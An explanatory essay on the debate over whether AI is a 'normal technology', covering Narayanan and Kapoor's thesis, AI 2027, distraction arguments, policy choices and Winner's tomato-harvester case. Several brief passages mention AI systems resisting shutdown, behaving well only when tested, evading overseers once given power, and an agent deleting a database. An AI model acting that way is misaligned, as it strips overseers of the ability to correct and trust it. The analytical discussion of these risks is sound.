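# Is AI just another tool? The normal-technology view, its rivals, and the charge that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from present problems

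## What is being argued about

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over what sort of technology AI is. Some expect it to follow electricity, the car and the internet, with large effects that arrive over decades and that people and institutions steer. Others expect it to become unlike any earlier technology, a system that outthinks people and improves itself, and they disagree about whether that will bring abundance or catastrophe. Other critics say that talk of either outcome draws attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he thinks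 the most urgent disagreements about AI policy come down to whether AI is "normal".

### Four things "just a tool" can mean

People who call AI "just a tool" may be describing today's systems, predicting what later systems will be like, recommending how everyone should treat AI, or setting a rule about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, openly make the first three claims in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. Some readers mistakenly thought they meant that AI is a small matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would, in an ideal world, have been a better title.

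Whether the description is right depends partly on which system is meant. A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can write, translate or summarise. On its own, it only answers text with text, which has no further effect until a person uses it. An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it act. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the model picks an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for systems that pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes moving from one kind of system to the other in its own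 work in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Its engineers once copied snippets of code out of a chatbot by hand, but its agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, disagrees. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on its own conduct, which machines cannot at present do. Harari and Margaryan are partly using "agent" to mean different things. Engineers call software that spends a night changing files without supervision an agent, whether or not it has intentions, and Margaryan's definition does not settle the practical worry that nobody is checking the software's steps.

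Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, accept the normal-technology description of AI but reject the forecast. In 2025 they and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agreed that AI will mostly function as a tool until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually everything. Kokotajlo's group thinks such systems will more likely than not appear within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The description they shared also needs rechecking as AI changes. Both groups wrote that AI before strong AGI would not work autonomously for long periods, and by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that one of its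 models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

The recommendation is about what people should do, and it would be pointless if AI could never be anything but a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can and should stay in control of AI. Kokotajlo's group rejects their forecast but agrees that nobody should give current systems autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. It adds that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, once the systems have been rigorously proven safe. Someone else might accept that every present system is a tool but reject the recommendation, and want to build successors that run whole companies unsupervised.

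The responsibility rule holds that a person or an organisation answers for what an AI system does, however much of the work the system did. Joel Hron, chief technology officer of the information company Thomson Reuters, writes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026) that when an AI system acts on a lawyer's behalf, the lawyer remains accountable and the system does not. The rule can apply even if AI is more than a tool, just as a dog's owner is liable for its bites in many places. Calling AI a tool also does not settle who is to blame. Contributors to AIhub, a website about AI research, point out that the usual method is to identify an actor, establish a duty and connect a breach of it to an injury. Courts and lawmakers developed that method for human actors who take decisions one after another, with causes that an investigator can trace. The method is hard to apply to an agent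 that deletes a database after a long chain of its own steps, and its developer, the firm that deployed it and the employee who typed the instruction can each blame the others.

### The vocabulary of the long-range debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely used term. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. "Strong AGI" also requires learning on the job, coping with new situations and coordinating with other systems, so an AI could beat experts on every written exam and still not qualify.

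Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept, as usually understood, is incoherent. The writer Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether one is possible (*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, 2026).

Those who do expect superintelligence often expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. The mathematician Irving John Good described such a loop in 1965. Under Anthropic's definition, recursive self-improvement requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Heavy use of AI in AI research does not meet that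 standard. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but people still chose most of the goals.

Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers and society intend, though developers, users and the wider public can intend different things. It differs from control, which is the ability to adjust or halt a system however it tends to behave. For example, a company that distrusts a model can still limit what the model can access.

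An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, for instance through an irreversible tyranny. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that in arguments about AI, the term nearly always means extinction. They distinguish two routes to it. People might use AI to cause the catastrophe, by accident or on purpose, for example by designing a pathogen. Or a highly capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist attempts to switch it off. The first route requires only a powerful tool, so someone who holds the tool view in all four senses can still consistently fear extinction.

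Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. On that view, extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today. But the fear of extinction does not depend on longtermism, since AI could kill people who are alive now. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the public dispute of September 2026. He said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts.

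### Two distraction arguments, and what either would have to prove

The charge that talk of distant futures distracts from present problems has two versions, which critics often conflate. In the first, visions of catastrophe lead journalists and lawmakers to worry about machines that do not exist yet and neglect biased data, misinformation and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this version from the popular press and trace the alleged distraction to four effects of extinction talk: it encourages hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, it helps companies turn public debate towards future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems.

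In the other version, the distraction comes from visions of abundance. If AI is about to cure most diseases and end scarcity, pollution from a data centre seems acceptable, and regulators seem to be keeping cures from the public. *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, an opinion article published by the American news site Truthout in autumn 2026, blames this outlook for decades of light regulation. It argues that lawmakers assumed technological progress inherently benefits society, and so feared that any rule would stifle it. The article also attacks doomsday warnings, as does Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, who considers panic about rogue minds and utopian hype equally bad guides to what the public should worry about.

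The two versions of the distraction charge are worth separating because they would have different observable effects. Fear of catastrophe tends to produce demands for more law, even if critics think the law has the wrong target, while hope of abundance tends to produce demands for less. Swoboda and colleagues find the catastrophe version largely unsupported, but they did not examine the abundance version, and their doubts do not apply to it.

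In its strongest form, either version is a claim about crowding out, meaning that one concern gets less attention, money or legislation than it would have had without another concern. The comparison is with something that never happened. Suppose a parliament passes ten laws against AI fraud and discrimination in a year when its members talk constantly about extinction. Crowding out would mean that it would have passed more than ten without that talk. A list of the harms it failed to address does not prove this, since it might have neglected them anyway because of lobbying or lack of interest. A rise from five laws the year before would not disprove it either, since the number might have reached fifteen without the talk.

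Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, ask whether each alleged effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it drew effort away from present harms. Investment shows why the second question matters. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while warnings of extinction multiplied. But they think ChatGPT's success brought in the money and faster development then prompted the warnings, the reverse of the causal order the critics propose. Their own evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew has the same limit as the critics' lists. It shows that people did not forget present harms, but not how much more interest there might have been without talk of existential risk.

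Whether talk of utopia and extinction distracts from present problems depends a good deal on what is scarce. A foundation with a fixed budget cannot give the same dollar to two causes. Public concern may be more able to expand, and Schneier and Sanders, though they wanted less apocalyptic talk, thought a civilisation could surely tackle more than one problem at a time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may help people who face discrimination today while doing little to prevent extinction.

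### Why the camps do not form a line

The normal-technology camp holds that AI will change society gradually, through adoption that people and institutions control. Writers who stress human choice hold that a tool's effects depend on who designs and deploys it, and under what rules. Those who expect a break with history think that AI will match and then surpass people, and that keeping it under human control may be very hard. AI developers with utopian hopes expect such systems to remove some of the oldest limits on human life. Critics who see this debate as a distraction hold that both the fear and the hope take attention and resources away from existing harms.

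The company head who promises an age of plenty and the activist who expects extinction both think that superintelligence would sweep aside whatever slows other technologies down, which the other camps dispute. Ranking people from cheerful to gloomy would hide this agreement by putting the two at opposite ends. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, that stand between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on power and low on bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology itself as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI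 to fit round them.

In medicine, for example, people in the executives' corner say superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Their opponents reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and ask whether trials could be made faster. They drew the chart to launch their own research organisation, which they place in the corner they think has too few people in it. The chart is a little unfair to the people they call determinists, some of whom would say they have thought about bottlenecks and expect AI to overcome them.

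People who doubt superintelligence can still worry about AI. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but thinks that pursuing it can cause harm. A contributor to the South African technology site ITWeb is similarly sceptical, but warns in *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* that AI can do major damage without ambitions of its own if somebody gives an unreliable system access and authority and then fails to monitor it.

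## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is coming, and they have written the fullest account of what to expect instead. They argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities or guessing what comes later. They say that someone at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also exclude military AI from the analysis.

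### From invention to diffusion

The argument rests on a division of technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is making products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adjust. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the online journal Jotwell in June 2026, gives an example. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

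Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles slow change at every stage. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, each with its own measure and obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the need to learn from real use |
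| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor also see an obstacle to invention, though it is less familiar than the others. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that new ideas replace old ones as quickly. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has since dominated the field for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the stages after invention would still take time.

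Adapting to a new technology can mean reorganising work around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners rearranged the building and the work around many small motors, which took decades. Some organisations never make such changes. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

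The stages matter because Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when somebody deploys it. A model that can draft contracts doesn't affect the legal profession until someone builds a product with it and a firm buys that product. Insurers, professional bodies and courts may also get involved, and any of these parties can change how the model is used or refuse it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so on this view the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. But the argument holds only if "deployment" includes use inside AI companies. When Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its code, the model is already doing consequential work without an outside buyer or regulator in between.

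The same reasoning explains why Narayanan and Kapoor have a low opinion of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. But the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, and lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. They think that the easier a task is to grade automatically, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

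A product also has to be reliable, which is different from being capable. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Its developer can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy per step, even though most of a customer's 20-step jobs will contain a mistake.

### The sepsis alarm

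Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used decades-old statistics, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used modern methods like transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag largely to safety, since a complex model is hard to test for every situation that may arise.

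Their main illustration is a tool from Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical-records software. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76–83%. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would score 50%. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the figure fell to 63% when University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on patients in their own hospital. The tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all patients in the hospital. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one real case.

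A later study suggests that the tool had looked better on paper partly because it was detecting that a doctor was already worried. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and start treatment, and those orders go into the records from which the tool makes its prediction. When researchers gave it only data from before any test or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*.

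Epic disputed the first study, telling the Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*). A rival system has done much better. In a two-year trial at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia, it identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases, according to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

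The episode is good evidence that a test score can mislead a hospital about how useful a product will be, but weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. Hospitals had widely adopted Epic's tool before anybody published an independent check of it, so the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on came late, and it came from academics who might never have investigated.

### The driverless car

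Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how slow adoption can hold back the technology itself. They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving software improves through a similar loop. As it gets better, it can handle more kinds of road, which gives developers more data to improve it further. But AlphaZero could lose millions of games without endangering anyone, whereas a car company has to keep every round of learning safe enough for public streets, so the process took more than two decades.

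Rare events add to the delay, as the scholar Ethan Zuckerman points out in his summary of the argument in Prospect. Shortly before Christmas 2025, for example, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dead traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent requests for confirmation to a remote team before driving on. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and cars stood in clusters at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

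Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to science and government. An AI system will probably need experiments on people to find out whether a drug works or how a tax changes behaviour, and societies will not and should not let those experiments multiply at the speed of software. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects this and most of the other speed limits. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), treats the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that current AI needs far more data than a teenager learning to drive, and suggests that later systems may not need so much.

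Some of the delay is also a choice, and possibly a bad one. A 2017 RAND Corporation report, which Semafor cites, found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years compared with waiting for much better ones. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were themselves citing resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. People can lift the limits they impose, so the forecast of slow change assumes that regulators, firms and the public will stay cautious, even when a rival firm or country is not.

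### Power, and the work left to people

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is confused to rank intelligence on a single scale with mice at the bottom, humans some way up and future AI far above, as those who expect superintelligence often do. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence that way across species. They prefer to ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans today have much the same brains as their ancestors of a few thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

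This argument depends heavily on the comparison with people who have AI's help. The comparison is plausible where a person brings something the system lacks, such as knowledge of a client or the authority to sign, but much less plausible where the person only slows the system down, as in chess at its highest level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is such a case but argue that few tasks resemble it. Enormous amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess, while performance in other tasks is limited by the randomness of events or a shortage of knowledge that only experiments can supply.

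"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that experts with modest software can already get almost all the available information out of the data. The 2025 guide adds that the limit on forecasting accuracy can change, since better polling, for example, allows better forecasts.

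If AI does more of the routine work and people stay in charge, jobs will change. Narayanan expects most human tasks eventually to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. He considers this no stranger than the Industrial Revolution, which redefined nearly all work. He uses radiology as a cautionary example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections instead showed the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one by one. He does not name a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

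In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said AI was already writing most code, yet employment of software engineers was still growing. He divides cognitive work into deciding, executing and delivering, each taking roughly a third of the time. AI shortens the execution, and the time saved goes into choosing what to build, then checking it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for it. Mounk asked why AI should stop at execution. He suggested that within ten years new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and dispense with much of the human judgement that older firms require. The employment figures cannot be used to test this suggestion, because they cover firms that existed before AI agents did.

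Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving everything it does. Such approval, they think, either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They also wouldn't rely on the model's own alignment for safety, because they consider it too brittle to stop misuse. Other methods fall between these two, such as auditing a system before and during its use, monitoring it so that people can step in when it behaves oddly, and giving it access only to what its task requires. For AI-written phishing emails, for instance, improving email filters and browser warnings would work better than training a model to refuse to write them, because the model often cannot detect whether a polite message about an invoice is fraudulent.

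They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. An AI should have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that takes orders absurdly literally would fail that test. This reasoning applies better to a system with poor judgement than to one that behaves well when it knows it is being tested. They accept that catastrophic misalignment is possible but call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss, a description the AI Futures Project disputes.

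### Policy when nobody knows which future is coming

A government that believes superintelligence is near would want different laws from one that believes AI is a normal technology, and either set of laws could do harm if the belief behind it is wrong. Officials who fear a system nobody can control may allow only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, since a few are easier to watch. If AI turns out to be normal, they will have created monopolies, concentrated power in those companies and the state, and left everyone dependent on a small number of systems with the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the opposite mistake is also possible. Encouraging open-source AI spreads power and helps defenders, but if superintelligence is real, it might release something that no one can take back.

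Narayanan and Kapoor do not think estimates of the probability of catastrophe can settle AI policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable record or set of rules for AI extinction, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom based on such estimates would be imposing a belief that reasonable people can reject.

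So they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Officials know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI, for example, because incident databases rely on news reports. The AI Futures Project says it shares several of their proposals, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend meeting the remaining dangers with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This covers a free press and fair labour markets as well as secure computers. Narayanan tells policymakers to worry more about unchecked capitalism than about superintelligence. He also wants them to help AI spread where it is useful, by paying for training, digitised public records and energy infrastructure. Ohm is sympathetic but finds the emphasis on resilience too mild. He thinks a small group of investors and companies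 will shape AI to increase their own power, and wishes Narayanan and Kapoor had confronted that cause directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the policy in May 2026 in answer to Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that growth and unemployment looked ordinary, but he thought that AI was developing dangerous abilities, in hacking and biology for instance, that surprised even its makers, and that governments might have to stop companies from releasing some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow diffusion offers no protection from misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. Their case on safety depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

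They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the legislature through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They use nuclear weapons to show how demanding such measures can become. Keeping the weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has been feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers.

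They also recall the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor use cybersecurity as their model for resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could knock major websites offline, and attackers had the advantage for a while. Defenders recovered by paying people who reported flaws, patching software faster and testing it automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find vulnerabilities far faster than people can. Defenders have gained more from these programs than attackers have, because defenders know their own systems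 better. For biological threats, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

The cybersecurity precedent is encouraging about hacking, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended. It applies less well to an engineered pathogen. A website that goes down can be back the next day with better software, but a pandemic may kill many people while defenders are still learning. Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all of these. A fair comparison would consider both restrictions and resilience as officials would actually carry them out. Narayanan and Kapoor still lean towards resilience, partly because better policymaking would help with every later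 technology. They also have no objection to milder steps, such as testing models before release to give defenders a head start.

### What they have clarified and what has changed

People have objected to the word "normal" from the beginning. Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt pretty abnormal to him. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, argued that the label didn't fit because Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. The education writer Audrey Watters rejects the label for different reasons in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

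Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in September 2025 that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. AI has already proved unpredictable too, they wrote. Few people foresaw the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They see this as a reason to build resilience, since a government cannot prevent harms it has not imagined.

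They also corrected people who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Their forecast does not require AI to stop improving, so the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against it. They separated their economic argument, that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without first solving alignment. A person can accept one without the other, as Thompson later did.

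Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In April 2025 they allowed that it might be possible but expected automation in AI research to grow gradually. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that its arrival would follow the usual patterns and would not require pausing AI or banning open-source models. In the September guide they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved.

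By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were building ways to detect recursive self-improvement. They founded a non-profit with Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement came first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues say that most existing tests use tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. They therefore set leading agents to work on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies in August 2026, and the lab intends to repeat the exercise as models improve. It still expects human and organisational change to set the pace.

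Narayanan and Kapoor's tone has also shifted. In 2025 they stressed that keeping control of AI would not need drastic policy interventions. The lab's founders now say that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change. The two statements are compatible, because a society might keep control of AI and still have to rebuild its schools and courts. The original essay opposed utopian and dystopian visions of superintelligence. In the two-by-two chart they published with Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor now also oppose people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. The founders give bans on AI legal advice as an example of how that attitude holds up progress.

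### What would count against it

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they call it a very weak claim. It holds only that AI's capabilities affect society through a long causal chain and that people can intervene along the way, so someone can accept it whatever effects they expect. This broad version rules out very little, because nearly every consequence of AI, including a catastrophe, would follow from somebody's decision to use it. A long causal chain can also unfold quickly. In *AI 2027*, companies and governments have to adopt the systems before the world changes, and they do so within a few years.

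Ohm still thinks the thesis is valuable because it puts the burden of proof on those who expect a break with all of history. That is a sensible place to start, but it depends on electricity and the internet being the right comparison, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The thesis becomes substantial only when Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI cannot speed up the slow links in the chain, and that people will remain able to intervene at them. Those claims could prove false. Large organisations in several fields, including fields like medicine where errors kill, might rebuild themselves around AI within two or three years. Even that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions set the pace if it happened because regulators had deliberately sped up drug trials, as the lab's founders would like. It would count against them if AI systems had made the institutions' consent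 irrelevant. Their safety argument would be seriously weakened if systems repeatedly passed audits and low-stakes trials, then evaded their overseers once given real power.

Forecasting is a cleaner test, provided the rules stay fixed. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat trained human teams by a clear margin over many events. In the original prediction, those teams had simple automated tools, so AI could win. The guide adds that advances in AI may improve both sides' performance. But if the human team can consult the same AI, it can always match the AI by copying its answers, and no result could refute the prediction.

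Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and confirming it will take a long time. Evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development may come sooner. If agents begin to produce open-ended research that experts accept, and each generation of models speeds up work on the next, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how AI progresses. They could still be right that hospitals and courts would change slowly, though such rapid progress would be the hardest test of that claim.

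## What it means to say that a tool's effects depend on human choices

The normal-technology thesis relies on people being able to step in between an invention and its effects. Journalists often give a simpler version of this idea, that AI is just a tool and everything depends on how we use it. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) compares AI with rockets, which can explore space or bomb villages, and concludes that with any technology it matters who uses it and how. Most people would accept this, but they disagree about which choices count and who gets to make them.

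### Three views of technology

The rocket comparison assumes the neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool favours nobody until someone uses it, so praise and blame belong to the user. Technological determinism, nearly the opposite view, holds that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. A determinist might say that once engineers had good steam engines, railways had to come, and suburbs and timetables with them.

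Others think people shape much of a technology's effects before anyone uses it. Those who fund and design a machine decide what it does well, what it costs and what skills it requires, and those decisions can favour some people over others for decades. On this view, design is a form of politics, so a government should ask who is paying for the research, in addition to training careful users and punishing bad ones as it should if tools are neutral.

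The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) made the best-known case for the design view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* By "politics" he means arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He thought determinism was naive, but he also distrusted the usual correction, that what matters is the economic system around a technology. Taken literally, that would mean machines do not matter at all.

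One of his examples is a Chicago factory where Cyrus McCormick II, who made harvesting machines, installed new moulding machines in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. They produced worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. He had wanted the machines in order to destroy the moulders' union rather than to improve the castings, and by then he had succeeded.

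### The tomato harvester

In Winner's most useful example, nobody plotted the outcome. Starting in the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, cutting the plants and shaking off the fruit. Crews had previously gone through each field three or four times, picking what was ripe. Because the machine handled the fruit roughly, researchers also bred tougher tomatoes, which were less tasty.

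The tomato harvester cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000. If the saving does not already account for the purchase price, a grower would have needed to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons to recover it. The machine therefore suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though those 600 produced substantially more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry.

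This case is difficult for the neutrality thesis because growers used the harvester for its intended purpose, picking tomatoes. More conscientious users would not have saved the small farms, but a smaller and cheaper machine might have. Winner cites two researchers who concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. He blames a longstanding tendency of public agricultural research to serve large businesses.

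Farmworkers and others sued the university, arguing that it was spending tax money on projects that helped a few private interests. The university replied that their argument would rule out all research with potential practical use. It had a point, since most useful inventions leave somebody worse off. Winner also does not estimate how many growers would have left the business without the harvester, so his account doesn't show how much of the fall from 4,000 to 600 it caused.

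Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features, which can matter just as much. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester, for instance, again changed how it affected wealth and power in Californian farming. But he thinks people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because afterwards they have spent the money, installed the equipment and formed habits around it.

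He separately considers the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, whoever owns them. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers who took over a cotton mill would still have to obey a strict timetable, because the steam engine set the pace. People's only real choice about such a technology would be whether to have it.

### The disputed bridges

Winner's most famous example is less well supported. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, deliberately made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses. He said this kept poor and black people away from Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

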